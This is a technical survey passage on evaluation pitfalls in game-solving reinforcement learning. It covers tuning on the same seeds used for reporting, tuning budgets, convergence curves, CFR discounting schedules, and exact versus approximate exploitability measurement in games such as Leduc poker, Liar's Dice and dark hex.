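Rudolph and colleagues re-ran five configurations with fresh seeds. This removes the bias from their main exploitability figure, which shows all five. They also plot learning curves for the best of the five, and choosing it on the same ten seeds brings back a little of the bias. If the five were equally good, the best would look about 0.37 seed-to-seed standard deviations better than it is, compared with 1.3 for the best of 50 configurations with three seeds each.

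Rerunning the selected configurations with fresh seeds corrects their reported scores, but if noise led to the wrong five, it doesn't recover the better ones that were dropped. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied this problem in tuning generally and found that in about 10% of cases, the selected configuration did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. This is another reason to include the defaults in a sweep.

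### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer and colleagues showed in 2023 how large the gap can be in reinforcement learning. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip up to a given height. The score is the negative of the reward, so lower is better. Each search had a budget of only ten full training runs, and they tested the chosen configuration on ten new seeds. One of their search methods, DEHB, combines Hyperband with an evolutionary algorithm.

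| Search method | Seeds used for tuning | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |

DEHB scored better during tuning but far worse afterwards. A paper that reported its own method on the tuning seeds and its baselines on new seeds could make the weaker method look several times stronger. Using more tuning seeds did not reliably help, partly because each configuration then takes more compute to test, so the search covers fewer configurations on the same budget. The result for one seed is also noisy, since DEHB's score of 341 has a standard deviation of 183. The table therefore shows how badly tuning can mislead on a small budget, not how much it usually does.

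In the multi-agent papers of 2026, it is now common to use separate seeds for tuning and for reported results. *TANDEM* keeps the seeds for its reported results out of the sweep. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* trains every trial configuration with 20 seeds and the chosen configuration with 100 new seeds on most of its tasks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) studies the same problem of tuning and reporting on the same data in image classification, by applying two selection rules to paired runs.

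### Checking the range

The simplest way to check whether a sweep's range was too narrow is to see whether the best value lies at its edge. In Walton and Lisy's RCFR sweep, for example, the best learning rate was the smallest they tried. Omi and colleagues checked this systematically. They measured the share of configurations that had at least one setting within 5% of a boundary, and compared that share in the best 10% of configurations with the share in all of them. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough. The largest was 4.8 points, for the algorithm CQL.

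Rudolph and colleagues ran a different check for PSRO. Their original sweep trained each new response for between 125 and 8,000 games. Presumably they suspected that longer training would produce better responses, so they tried a second range, from 2,500 to 160,000. They describe it as wider, but it spans the same factor of 64, with both ends 20 times higher. The table shows the exploitability that the best tenth of the 50 configurations reached or beat.

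| Game | 125 to 8,000 games per response | 2,500 to 160,000 games per response |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Dark hex | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Results became worse in all four games, and in the higher range the median configuration scored 1, the worst possible score. This is probably because training was limited to 10 million steps. At the default of 1,000 games per response, or roughly 10,000 steps, the limit allows about 1,000 responses. At 20,000 games, the middle of the higher range, it allows about 50, and at 160,000 about six. PSRO then has only a few policies to mix, even if each one is good.

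The check is good evidence that training each response for longer does not fix PSRO's poor results within 10 million steps. It doesn't cover longer total runs, in which PSRO might have time to train many responses and train each one well. It also leaves out Liar's Dice and changes the range of only one of the eight settings.

### One configuration for every game, or one for each

A team can tune an algorithm separately for each game or choose a single configuration for all of them. Separate tuning shows how well the algorithm can do after a sweep on each game, while a single configuration shows how well it is likely to do on a new game without a sweep.

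Patterson and colleagues compared the two approaches on six small single-agent tasks. They trained four algorithms 250 times with every configuration, which gave them a reliable ranking for each task, and then resampled those runs to simulate 10,000 papers with far fewer seeds. With separate tuning, the simulated papers often ranked the algorithms wrongly, and the errors almost vanished only at 100 runs (1% on Acrobot, none on the other tasks):

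| Task, hardest to rank first | Wrong ranking with 3 runs | With 10 runs | With 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWorld | 54% | 19% | 14% |
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| MountainCar | 22% | 9% | 7% |
| PuddleWorld | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| LunarLander | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% |

They then chose one configuration per algorithm by its average score across all six tasks, using three runs per configuration, and re-ran each chosen configuration 250 times. The overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The procedure took 1,762 hours of computing, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs. However, the overall ranking is easier to get right because averaging over six tasks cancels much of the noise. Rankings within individual tasks were less consistent.

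One of the four, a variant of DQN, looked reliable with separate tuning but did worse than random play on two tasks when it used the same configuration everywhere.

To save compute, Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing the configuration on two of the six tasks and evaluating it on all six. The ranking changed greatly depending on which two tasks they picked, even with 100 runs per configuration. This is a problem for Castro's recommendation to tune on one set of environments and compare algorithms on another. Only five games are available, and four of them are variants on a 3×3 board. Settings tuned on the tic-tac-toe games may not suit Liar's Dice, and an algorithm could lose simply because its settings transferred less well than those of the others.

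Newer work gives mixed evidence on whether good hyperparameter values carry over to other settings. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score for how consistently the same values remain good when training conditions change. According to Castro, the study also found that an algorithm's sensitivity and the resulting ranking vary widely between environments. Omi and colleagues found that the settings that matter most change from dataset to dataset, but default configurations built from their sweeps still worked well on other datasets, though they had 114 datasets to learn from.

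Rudolph and colleagues selected configurations separately for each game, so their results show how well each algorithm performs when tuned for that game. They count 350 configurations in total, 50 for each of seven algorithms, so each algorithm apparently used the same 50 in every game. Anyone with the run records could therefore find the best single configuration for each algorithm across all five games without training anything new. The algorithms might rank differently under this selection, since one that needs different settings in each game would drop.

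### What an equal budget means

Most authors now promise that every method received the same tuning budget, but they count it in different ways.

| Study | Tuning budget |
|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | 50 configurations for every algorithm, which have 7 to 15 settings |
| *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* | 30 for every method, although one has two extra settings |
| *PLATO* | 50 for every method |
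| *TANDEM* | the same budget for every method, but trial runs three times longer for some |
| *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions* | 80 for methods with an extra setting, 40 for the others |

*PLATO* (2026) presents a learning method for teams whose members and tasks change. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares variants of PPO, some of which set separate limits on increases and decreases in an action's probability.

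It seems fair to give an algorithm with more settings a larger budget, but the number of settings is a poor guide. In the calculation above, the chance of success depends only on how many settings have to be right. PPG has 15 settings and PPO has eight, yet if three matter in each case, 50 draws serve both equally well. An extra setting that matters raises the cost a lot. If it too must take one of its two best values out of seven, random search needs 3.5 times as many draws for the same chance of success, so a doubling from 40 to 80 would only partly compensate. (The trust-region study uses a search method that learns from earlier trials, which should need fewer.)

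Sweeping extra settings can also do harm. Suppose three settings must be right and four others each have two values out of seven that ruin a run. Adding those four to the sweep lowers the chance that 50 draws include a good configuration from 69% to 26%. The experimenter could avoid this by leaving the four at their defaults, if the defaults are sound and the experimenter knows which four they are.

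Algorithms given equal trials can still use different amounts of computing time. Rudolph and colleagues gave every run 10 million steps, but algorithms differ in how much computation they do per step. If one algorithm takes four times as long per run as another, it can try only about 12 configurations in the time the other tries 50. Its chance of finding three right settings then drops to about 25%. Equal trials are better for finding out what an algorithm can achieve, and equal computing time is better for deciding which one to use on a fixed budget. Eimer and colleagues add that budgeting by time also requires comparable hardware.

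An algorithm's dependence on tuning is worth measuring alongside its performance. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) examined several versions of PPO that normalise inputs or other quantities. Its results suggest that some of the improvements came from a greater reliance on tuning. Such a version could beat another algorithm after a large sweep but lose to it after a small one.

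Omi and colleagues trained 200 hyperparameter configurations for most combinations of algorithm and dataset, then compared the results with those of smaller sweeps. In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In Atari games, the ranking settled after 10 to 25 configurations, while the best score kept improving. Across 49 datasets, tuning also moved the IQL algorithm ahead of BCQ.

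By that standard, 50 configurations per algorithm is a reasonable budget, though learning by self-play may behave differently from learning from recorded data. Rudolph and colleagues' runs could test this, because their 50 configurations are independent random draws, so any 10 or 25 of them form a smaller sweep of the same kind. Repeatedly choosing such subsets and ranking the algorithms each time would show how many configurations it takes for the ranking to stabilise, and whether any of the specialised algorithms was still gaining on the others at 50.

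## Convergence rates and where training is stopped

A sweep ranks configurations by their exploitability at the end of a run, so the length of the run affects which configuration ranks first. It can also change which algorithm ranks first, because two algorithms that would both approach a Nash equilibrium with enough training may still differ a hundredfold in exploitability when an experiment stops.

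### Speed and final level

The convergence rate is how fast exploitability falls as training proceeds. Many curves roughly follow a power law,

$$\text{exploitability}(x) \approx C\,x^{-p},$$

where $x$ is the amount of training, $p$ sets the rate and $C$ sets the height. Final performance is the height of the curve at the last point. An algorithm with a small $C$ and a small $p$ looks good early and then improves slowly, and one with larger values of both can overtake it.

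Let $x$ be the number of steps divided by 100,000. Suppose algorithm A has exploitability $x^{-0.25}$ and algorithm B has $2x^{-0.5}$. The curves cross where $x^{0.25} = 2$, so $x = 16$, or 1.6 million steps.

| Steps | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1.6 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 million | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.06 |

A paper that stops training at 1 million steps correctly reports that A is better than B, and a paper that stops at 10 million correctly reports that B is better. A would need 62.5 million steps to reach the 0.20 that B reaches after 10 million.

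Curves cross in real experiments too. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, compared two faster versions of CFR on endgames of no-limit Texas hold'em. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration, and linear CFR gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$. The experiments ran for 32,768 iterations, although users usually stop after 100 to 1,000. In some endgames, linear CFR was far ahead in that early range, but CFR+ did better in the long run. Brown and Sandholm argue that the early range matters more, which is right for someone who needs a poker strategy soon.

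*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses neural networks in games where a player can choose any amount, such as a bet of any size. Its method represents a strategy as a mix of several bell curves over the amounts. This method reached strong strategies much sooner than PSRO, but PSRO got closer to equilibrium with longer training. PSRO adds one bell curve per iteration, so it eventually has more to mix.

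High final exploitability can also mean either that an algorithm learns slowly or that it has stopped improving. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, trained every learning algorithm for 300,000 games. NFSP's exploitability fell slowly from 1.83 to 1.16, while that of a deep policy gradient method levelled off near 0.37. NFSP might well have continued to improve with more games, since OpenSpiel's example for Leduc poker trains it on 20 million, 67 times as many. More games would probably not help the policy gradient method.

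MMD with a fixed magnet stops improving by design. In *GARIP* (2026), which proposes a self-play method that pulls toward a running average of past play, MMD levelled off at 0.54 in Kuhn poker and 0.55 in Leduc, while the new method reached 0.076 and 0.074. The new method also beat CFR in Leduc, where CFR reached 0.116 after the same 3,000 iterations. *GARIP* rightly calls the CFR figure a reference point and not a converged baseline, because it would have kept falling with more iterations.

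A replication can also match the final level without matching the rate, as Walton and Lisy's policy gradient runs in Kuhn poker did.

### What the horizontal axis counts

A rate means nothing without a unit of training, and papers use at least six.

| Axis | One unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | one update of the algorithm, such as a CFR pass over the whole game | how long an update takes |
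| Episodes | one complete game | the length of a game, and network training between games |
| Environment steps | one move | network training between moves |
| Nodes touched | one visit to a point in the game tree | all computation apart from the visits |
| Pool size | one stored policy | the cost of training and evaluating that policy |
| Wall-clock time | one second | nothing, but it depends on the hardware and the code |

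Brown and Sandholm found a case in which measuring convergence by running time instead of by iteration reverses the result. They replaced CFR's rule for turning regrets into probabilities with another rule, NormalHedge, and exploitability fell faster per iteration in two of the four poker endgames. But each iteration took five times as long in their code, so NormalHedge was slower in practice.

For versions of CFR that sample the game tree, researchers counted nodes touched instead of iterations. Each iteration of a sampling method visits only a small part of the tree, so comparing it by iterations with methods that traverse the full tree would make it look very slow. Node counts are also the same on every computer.

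Walton and Lisy plot PSRO results against total pool length, which corrects for meta-solvers that add policies at different rates. In a two-player game, a meta-solver that adds one policy per player per iteration will have added 20 policies after ten iterations, while one that adds two per player will have added 40. If exploitability depends only on pool size, the second meta-solver looks twice as fast when plotted against iterations, but the two curves coincide when plotted against total pool length.

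Pool length is a poor guide to how much computation a run uses. If each player already has 50 policies, adding one more to each creates 101 new entries in the payoff table. At 1,000 simulated games per entry, that is 101,000 games. Training the two new policies takes only 2,000 games at the default settings that Rudolph and colleagues used. A plot with only training games on its axis would therefore leave out about 98% of the games played.

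Two papers can also use the same number for training budgets of different sizes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trained each algorithm for 10 million episodes, while Rudolph and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, which is only about a million games at very roughly ten steps per game on a 3×3 board.

### The average policy and the last policy

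In fictitious play and CFR, only the average policy converges, and the latest policy, called the last iterate, may keep cycling. Methods such as R-NaD aim for last-iterate convergence, in which the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The average policy and the last iterate of one training run have separate exploitability curves, so a paper has to state which one it plots.

*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), another study of takeover auctions, compared the exploitability of the last policy with that of policies averaged over training. Its games are small enough to write out a network's whole policy as a table. Over three seeds, the last policy had a mean exploitability of 0.052, compared with 0.021 when the tabulated probabilities were averaged and 0.026 when the network's weights were averaged. Averaging therefore cut exploitability by half or more without any change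 to the training. The study's averages for policy gradient methods leave out the first half of training, which it acknowledges gives them an advantage over NFSP and Deep CFR, whose averages cover the whole run.

In larger games, the network that imitates the average policy in NFSP and Deep CFR adds an error of its own. Suppose that replacing a player's exact average policy with the network's imitation changes the payoff against any opponent by at most $\delta$. Then

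$$\text{exploitability}(\text{network}) \;\le\; \text{exploitability}(\text{exact average}) + \delta,$$

because each of the two best-response payoffs rises by at most $\delta$, and exploitability is half their sum. More iterations shrink the first term but not necessarily the second. The curve can therefore flatten near $\delta$ while the underlying algorithm is still converging, and a reader may blame the game-solving method for a policy network that is too small or trained too briefly.

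The choice also matters for methods that do not need an average. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) modifies PPO to pull the policy toward a running average of its own past network weights instead of toward uniform play. In tests on nine game variants with 24 seeds each, the averaged network was often less exploitable than the current policy.

### Tabular solvers as a control case

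Sampling noise, network error and tuning all affect the curves of deep learning methods, so the convergence rate is hard to isolate. Tabular solvers avoid these problems because they compute every update exactly. Rudolph and colleagues ran several of them for 512 iterations on the four 3×3 board games. The table shows exploitability in three of the games. Discounted CFR (DCFR) shrinks old regrets, and predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) uses the latest regrets as a prediction of the next ones.

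| Solver | Abrupt dark hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
| CFR | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| DCFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| PCFR+ | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |

Exploitability in every row would fall to zero with unlimited iterations, so the rows differ only in how fast they converge. In abrupt dark hex, fictitious play is about 190 times as exploitable as DCFR when both stop at iteration 512.

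The number of extra iterations a slower solver needs depends on its convergence rate. After 512 iterations in the same game, plain CFR is about 29 times as exploitable as DCFR. If plain CFR's exploitability falls as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations, it needs about 15,000 iterations to match DCFR at 512. If it falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, it needs about 440,000.

The fourth game, ordinary dark hex, doesn't separate the solvers. The first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, and every solver got below one millionth.

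The ranking of the tabular solvers did not carry over to the deep learning methods in the same study. NFSP, which builds on fictitious play, generally did better than ESCHER, which builds on CFR. Building on a fast tabular solver is evidently not enough when the regrets come from sampled games and a neural network has to learn them.

### The three discounting settings

CFR is slow partly because bad early iterations affect its regrets for too long. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first iteration, CFR plays each with probability one third and loses about 333,333 on average. The first two actions therefore both get a regret of about 333,333, and the difference of 1 between them is tiny by comparison. CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to play only the best action. Linear CFR takes 970, because it quickly reduces the weight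 of the first iteration.

Discounted CFR generalises this idea with three settings. After iteration $t$, it multiplies

- each positive regret total by $\dfrac{t^\alpha}{t^\alpha + 1}$,
- each negative regret total by $\dfrac{t^\beta}{t^\beta + 1}$,
- the running sum for the average policy by $\left(\dfrac{t}{t+1}\right)^\gamma$.

A larger $\alpha$ or $\beta$ discounts past regrets less, and a larger $\gamma$ discounts past policies more. Several known algorithms correspond to particular settings.

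| Algorithm | $\alpha$ (positive regrets) | $\beta$ (negative regrets) | $\gamma$ (average policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | no discount | no discount | 0 |
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+, as Brown and Sandholm ran it | no discount | reset to zero | 2 |
| DCFR, recommended | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

With $\beta = 0$, the multiplier for negative regrets is always one half, so an action that did badly for a long time can be played again within a few iterations if it starts to do well. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the multiplier for positive regrets is already 0.999 at iteration 100, so discounting shrinks only the contributions of early iterations by much.

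For a fixed $\gamma$, iteration $t$ has a weight proportional to $t^\gamma$ in the average after $T$ iterations, so the first $k$ iterations make up about $(k/T)^{\gamma+1}$ of the average. The first tenth of a run accounts for 10% of the average at $\gamma = 0$ and 0.1% at $\gamma = 2$.

Brown and Sandholm found that the best values differ from game to game, so 1.5, 0 and 2 are a default in the same sense as a library's learning rate. It is a good one. With these values, DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in every game they tried, usually by a factor of two or three, although the two were essentially identical in the card game Goofspiel. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 made little difference in the poker endgames but did noticeably worse in Goofspiel. (It has a practical use, since it lets the regrets of bad actions fall without limit, and a solver can then skip those actions and save time.)

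### Schedules that depend on the planned length

Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, change the three settings during the run. Their main schedule for a run of $n$ iterations is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{3t}{n}, \qquad \beta = -1 - \frac{2t}{n}, \qquad \gamma = 30 - \frac{5t}{n}.$$

The starting value of $\gamma$ matters most. At $\gamma = 2$, the multiplier on the policy sum passes 0.9 after 19 iterations. With the schedule, it takes 272 iterations, so early play has almost no weight in the average.

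Zhang and colleagues tested their schedules in ten games for 1,000 iterations. PCFR+ with the schedule for $\gamma$ ended with exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude below that of the best earlier method, on average. This average can mislead because the scheduled method's exploitability falls exponentially in a few games, so the ratio keeps growing long after both strategies are good enough for any practical purpose. Poker researchers consider a game essentially solved when a strategy loses only a thousandth of a big blind per game. The number of iterations each method needs to reach a fixed exploitability would better measure the time saved.

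The gains also vary by game. In six-sided Liar's Dice, Leduc and a larger version of Leduc, the exploitability of scheduled DCFR was less than a tenth that of scheduled PCFR+. The best starting value of $\gamma$ was 30 in Kuhn poker and 15 in four-card Goofspiel. For the limited-information version of that game, Zhang and colleagues say that larger values consistently help in one experiment but that 15 is best in another.

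Their theory doesn't predict this speed. The proven bound for scheduled DCFR grows with the largest $\gamma$, and when that is 30, its main term is about 14 times looser than the bound Brown and Sandholm proved for ordinary DCFR. Such bounds guarantee convergence but are a poor way to rank methods.

Because $n$ appears in the formulas, the user has to choose the stopping point in advance. At iteration 1,000, $\gamma$ is 25 in a run planned for 1,000 iterations and 29.5 in a run planned for 10,000. The start of a long run therefore differs from a complete short run, and replicating a result requires the planned length as well as the starting values. In five-card Goofspiel, the scheduled PCFR+ dropped sharply at around iteration 800, which a plot ending at 700 would not have shown.

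Automated search can build the stopping point into an algorithm even more directly. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations. The winning program ignores the first 500 iterations when it computes the average policy. Removing this rule raised exploitability about a hundredfold on games outside the search. The program had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games, against competitors that included Zhang and colleagues' scheduled PCFR+. But a run stopped at iteration 400 has no average policy, and a delay of 500 iterations may not suit a run of 10,000.

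Deep learning methods have schedules of this kind too. In one of Maidment and colleagues' games, players have to steer across a grid to play rock, paper or scissors, and lose heavily if they miss the right square. Ordinary PPO with a linearly shrinking entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million steps and then improved late in the run, while the modified PPO converged by 2 million. The baseline probably improved once the bonus was too weak to keep the players wandering, in which case a shorter planned run would have brought the improvement earlier.

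Rudolph and colleagues also lower the learning rate during training in their PPO, PPG and MMD runs. In their preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving beyond 10 million steps. Extending a finished run would not show how well an algorithm does in 20 million steps, because the learning rate schedule and the hyperparameters selected in the sweep were chosen for the shorter run.

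### Discounting with neural networks

Deep CFR's memory of past regrets works for plain and linear CFR, where each stored regret has a simple weight. The faster variants can't use it because they reset or discount the running total, which depends on what happened at each earlier step.

Xu and colleagues solved this by training each new network on the output of the previous one. The target for an action is the old network's total, set to zero if negative and multiplied by the $\alpha$ discount, plus the newly sampled advantage. A separate network learns the average policy, with each example weighted by $(t/T)^\gamma$. In eight games with up to about 81,000 information states, the new methods converged faster than Deep CFR and most of the other baselines in most games, over four seeds. Replacing the discounting rule with linear or plain CFR slowed convergence, and the rules ranked in the same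 order as in the tabular case. So the tabular ranking can also hold with neural networks, at least in small games and when nothing else in the program changes.

Xu and colleagues searched five values each for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and kept the pair with the lowest final exploitability. The selected $\alpha$ for one of the two new methods was 2, the smallest value tried, so a smaller one might converge faster.

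The baselines had less tuning. Xu and colleagues took the NFSP and Deep CFR settings from Walton and Lisy's report, but raised the number of Deep CFR traversals to 10,000 because it helped. Their NFSP settings also differ from those Walton and Lisy tuned for Leduc. The network has three layers of 64 units instead of four layers of 128, the memory of recent play is five times larger, and the memory of past best responses is a quarter as large. The slow NFSP curves in their plots therefore come from a configuration Walton and Lisy did not check.

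## Exact and approximate measures, and the size of the test game

Two teams can train the same algorithm with the same settings for the same number of steps and still publish results that can't be compared, because they tested it in different games or measured exploitability differently. An exact calculation of exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, but until 2025 hardly anyone could run one in a game much larger than Leduc poker. For larger games, researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses or had programs play each other, and both methods can give misleading results.

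### The games behind the published results

Rudolph and colleagues list 24 related papers and the games in which each tested its method. Eighteen report exact exploitability in Leduc poker, one reports it only in Kuhn poker, and five report no exact figure. The largest game with an exact figure is Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player.

The five games in their own comparison are about 240 to 1,100 times larger than that. In phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, where the opponent's pieces are hidden, a player who picks an occupied cell must choose another under the classical rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules. In Liar's Dice, each player rolls in secret, and the players take turns raising a bid on how many dice show a certain face until one calls "liar".

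| Game | Information states | Game states |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex, 2×2 | 94 | 471 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 9,457 |
| Liar's Dice, one four-sided die each | 1,024 | 8,181 |
| Battleship, 2×2 | 3,286 | 10,069 |
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 294,883 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 5.99 million | 19.9 billion |
| Dark hex, 3×3 | 6.07 million | 19.1 billion |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.73 million | 236 million |
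| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.31 million | 27.1 billion |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 | 27.33 million | 29.3 billion |

A large game can be an easy test. In ordinary 3×3 dark hex, the first player has a winning strategy, so the second player loses every game to a best response, whatever its policy. Exploitability therefore depends only on how close the first player's policy is to guaranteeing a win.

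### Two sizes for the same Liar's Dice

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) also computes exact exploitability in Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. It reports 52.4 million information states for the game, more than three times the 15.73 million in the table. The rules do not explain the difference, since both papers describe OpenSpiel's bidding rule, under which a new bid must raise the quantity, or raise the face without lowering the quantity.

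That rule makes the game easy to count by hand. With four dice and five faces there are 20 possible bids, which come in a fixed order, so each can occur at most once. A bidding history is therefore a subset of the 20 bids, and there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, of them. The player to move also knows their own roll. Two five-sided dice have 15 possible rolls if their order doesn't matter and 25 if it does. The published figures then come out as follows:

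| | Information states | Game states |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | $15 \times 2^{20}$ = 15.73 million | $15^2 \times 2^{20}$ = 235.9 million |
| Fan and Farina | $25 \times 2^{21}$ = 52.4 million | $25^2 \times 2^{21}$ = 1.31 billion |

The papers differ in both encoding and counting. Fan and Farina treat a 2 and a 5 as a different roll from a 5 and a 2, which fits their description of the network, where each die has its own set of inputs. The remaining factor of two most likely comes from counting finished games, because any history with at least one bid can end in a call of "liar", which almost exactly doubles the number of histories. Counting both players' views of every position would also double the information states, but not the game states. Neither paper gives its formula, so this is a reconstruction, but it matches all four published figures.

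The difference should not affect exploitability. The order of the dice doesn't affect any payoff and the opponent never sees it, so a policy that plays the two orders differently is exactly as exploitable as one that plays the average of the two. But the difference can mislead a reader who compares game sizes. Liar's Dice is the largest of the three games that Fan and Farina use by their count, but the smallest by the other count.

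### Precision in small games, generalisation in large ones

A training run of 10 million steps visits each of Leduc's information states more than 10,000 times on average. In abrupt dark hex, the same run can reach at most 10 million of the 27.3 million information states, so it misses at least 63% of them. The network that Rudolph and colleagues gave every algorithm has about 524,000 weights between its hidden layers, or about 560 weights for each information state in Leduc and one for every 52 information states in abrupt dark hex.

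In Leduc, a network can memorise a policy and correct it thousands of times, and the best methods differ in how closely they match the equilibrium probabilities. In abrupt dark hex, the network has to play sensibly in situations it has never seen in training, and a best response will steer the game towards situations where it plays badly. Rudolph and colleagues consider these fundamentally different challenges. They suspect, for example, that the exact form of the penalty that limits each policy update matters a great deal in tabular settings and much less with neural networks.

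Rankings from small games can therefore change in larger ones. When *NashDreamer* compared two existing methods, MMD converged faster than R-NaD in the small games. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, which is too large for exact calculation, R-NaD finished ahead, with an estimated NashConv of 0.36 against 0.73 for MMD. In 5×5 Battleship, MMD was slightly ahead again, at 1.02 against 1.16, but the ranges across seeds overlap. All the MMD runs used one fixed configuration, so tuning might explain part of the reversal in Goofspiel.

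### Exact exploitability with millions of information states

The usual way to compute a best response goes through the whole game tree, which has 27 billion states in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a package that avoids building the tree. The package needs the policy as a table, so a program first has to query the network at every information state.

1. It converts each policy to *sequence form*, which stores one weight for each sequence of a player's own moves, equal to the product of their probabilities. If a player bets with probability 0.5 and would later call with probability 0.4, "bet, then call" has weight 0.2. This form is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree.
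2. It calculates what each sequence earns against the opponent. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' weights and $A$ is the matrix of payoffs, the first player expects $x^\top A y$, and $Ay$ lists the earnings of each of the first player's sequences. The matrix is too big to store, so the program generates payoffs as it needs them. In the board games, it divides the work among processor threads by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves.
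3. It finds the best response in one backward pass over the information states. Starting from the last decisions, it picks the action that earns most at each one and carries the total back to the decision before it. It does this for both players, and half the sum of the two results is the exploitability.

A decision from Kuhn poker shows what the second and third steps do. Suppose the first player always bets with a king and bets with a jack half the time. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6. A call wins or loses 2 chips, and a fold loses 1.

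$$\text{call: } \tfrac16 \cdot 1 \cdot (-2) + \tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = -\tfrac16, \qquad \text{fold: } \tfrac16 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = -\tfrac14$$

Calling loses less, so the best response calls. The backward pass makes one comparison of this kind at every information state.

In Liar's Dice, the bids are public and the rolls are independent, so the program can handle all rolls together at each bidding history. Rudolph and colleagues timed both programs on a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory:

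| Game | OpenSpiel | exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 5 s | 0.04 s |
| Liar's Dice, two three-sided dice each | 10 s | 0.04 s |
| Liar's Dice, two four-sided dice each | 527 s | 0.45 s |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | out of memory | 11 s |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, both versions | out of memory | 27 s |
| Dark hex 3×3, both versions | out of memory | 47 s |

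As expected, the running time grows in proportion to the number of information states. By the formula above, going from four-sided to five-sided dice multiplies that number by 24, and the running time also rises by a factor of 24. At these speeds, a team can compute an exact learning curve, but a hundred measurements during one run of phantom tic-tac-toe would take 45 minutes on the same machine.

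Another way to keep the exact measure is to design games that are hard to learn but easy to evaluate. Maidment and colleagues did this with grid games, in which a player makes a move in a small game such as Kuhn poker by walking to a square. The players cannot see each other on the grid, so a program can calculate the probability that a policy ends on each square. These probabilities define a policy for the small game, with an added forfeit for missing every square, and the exploitability of that policy is easy to compute. The method works only for games built in this way.

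### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{160}$ decision points, so no exact calculation is possible. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the observation that once one player's policy stops changing, the other player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the policy.
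2. Train an opponent against it with reinforcement learning, once in each seat.
3. Play many games between the trained opponent and the frozen policy, and record the opponent's average winnings.
4. Add the winnings from the two seats to get approximate NashConv, and halve the sum to get approximate exploitability.

On average, no trained opponent can earn more than a best response, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. How far below it falls depends on the opponent. Timbers and colleagues used a strong one, which combined a neural network with tree search and used the frozen policy itself to work out which hidden cards were likely. They checked it in two small games, against a policy that plays at random and one trained with A2C, a basic policy gradient method:

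| Game | Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Found by the trained opponent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

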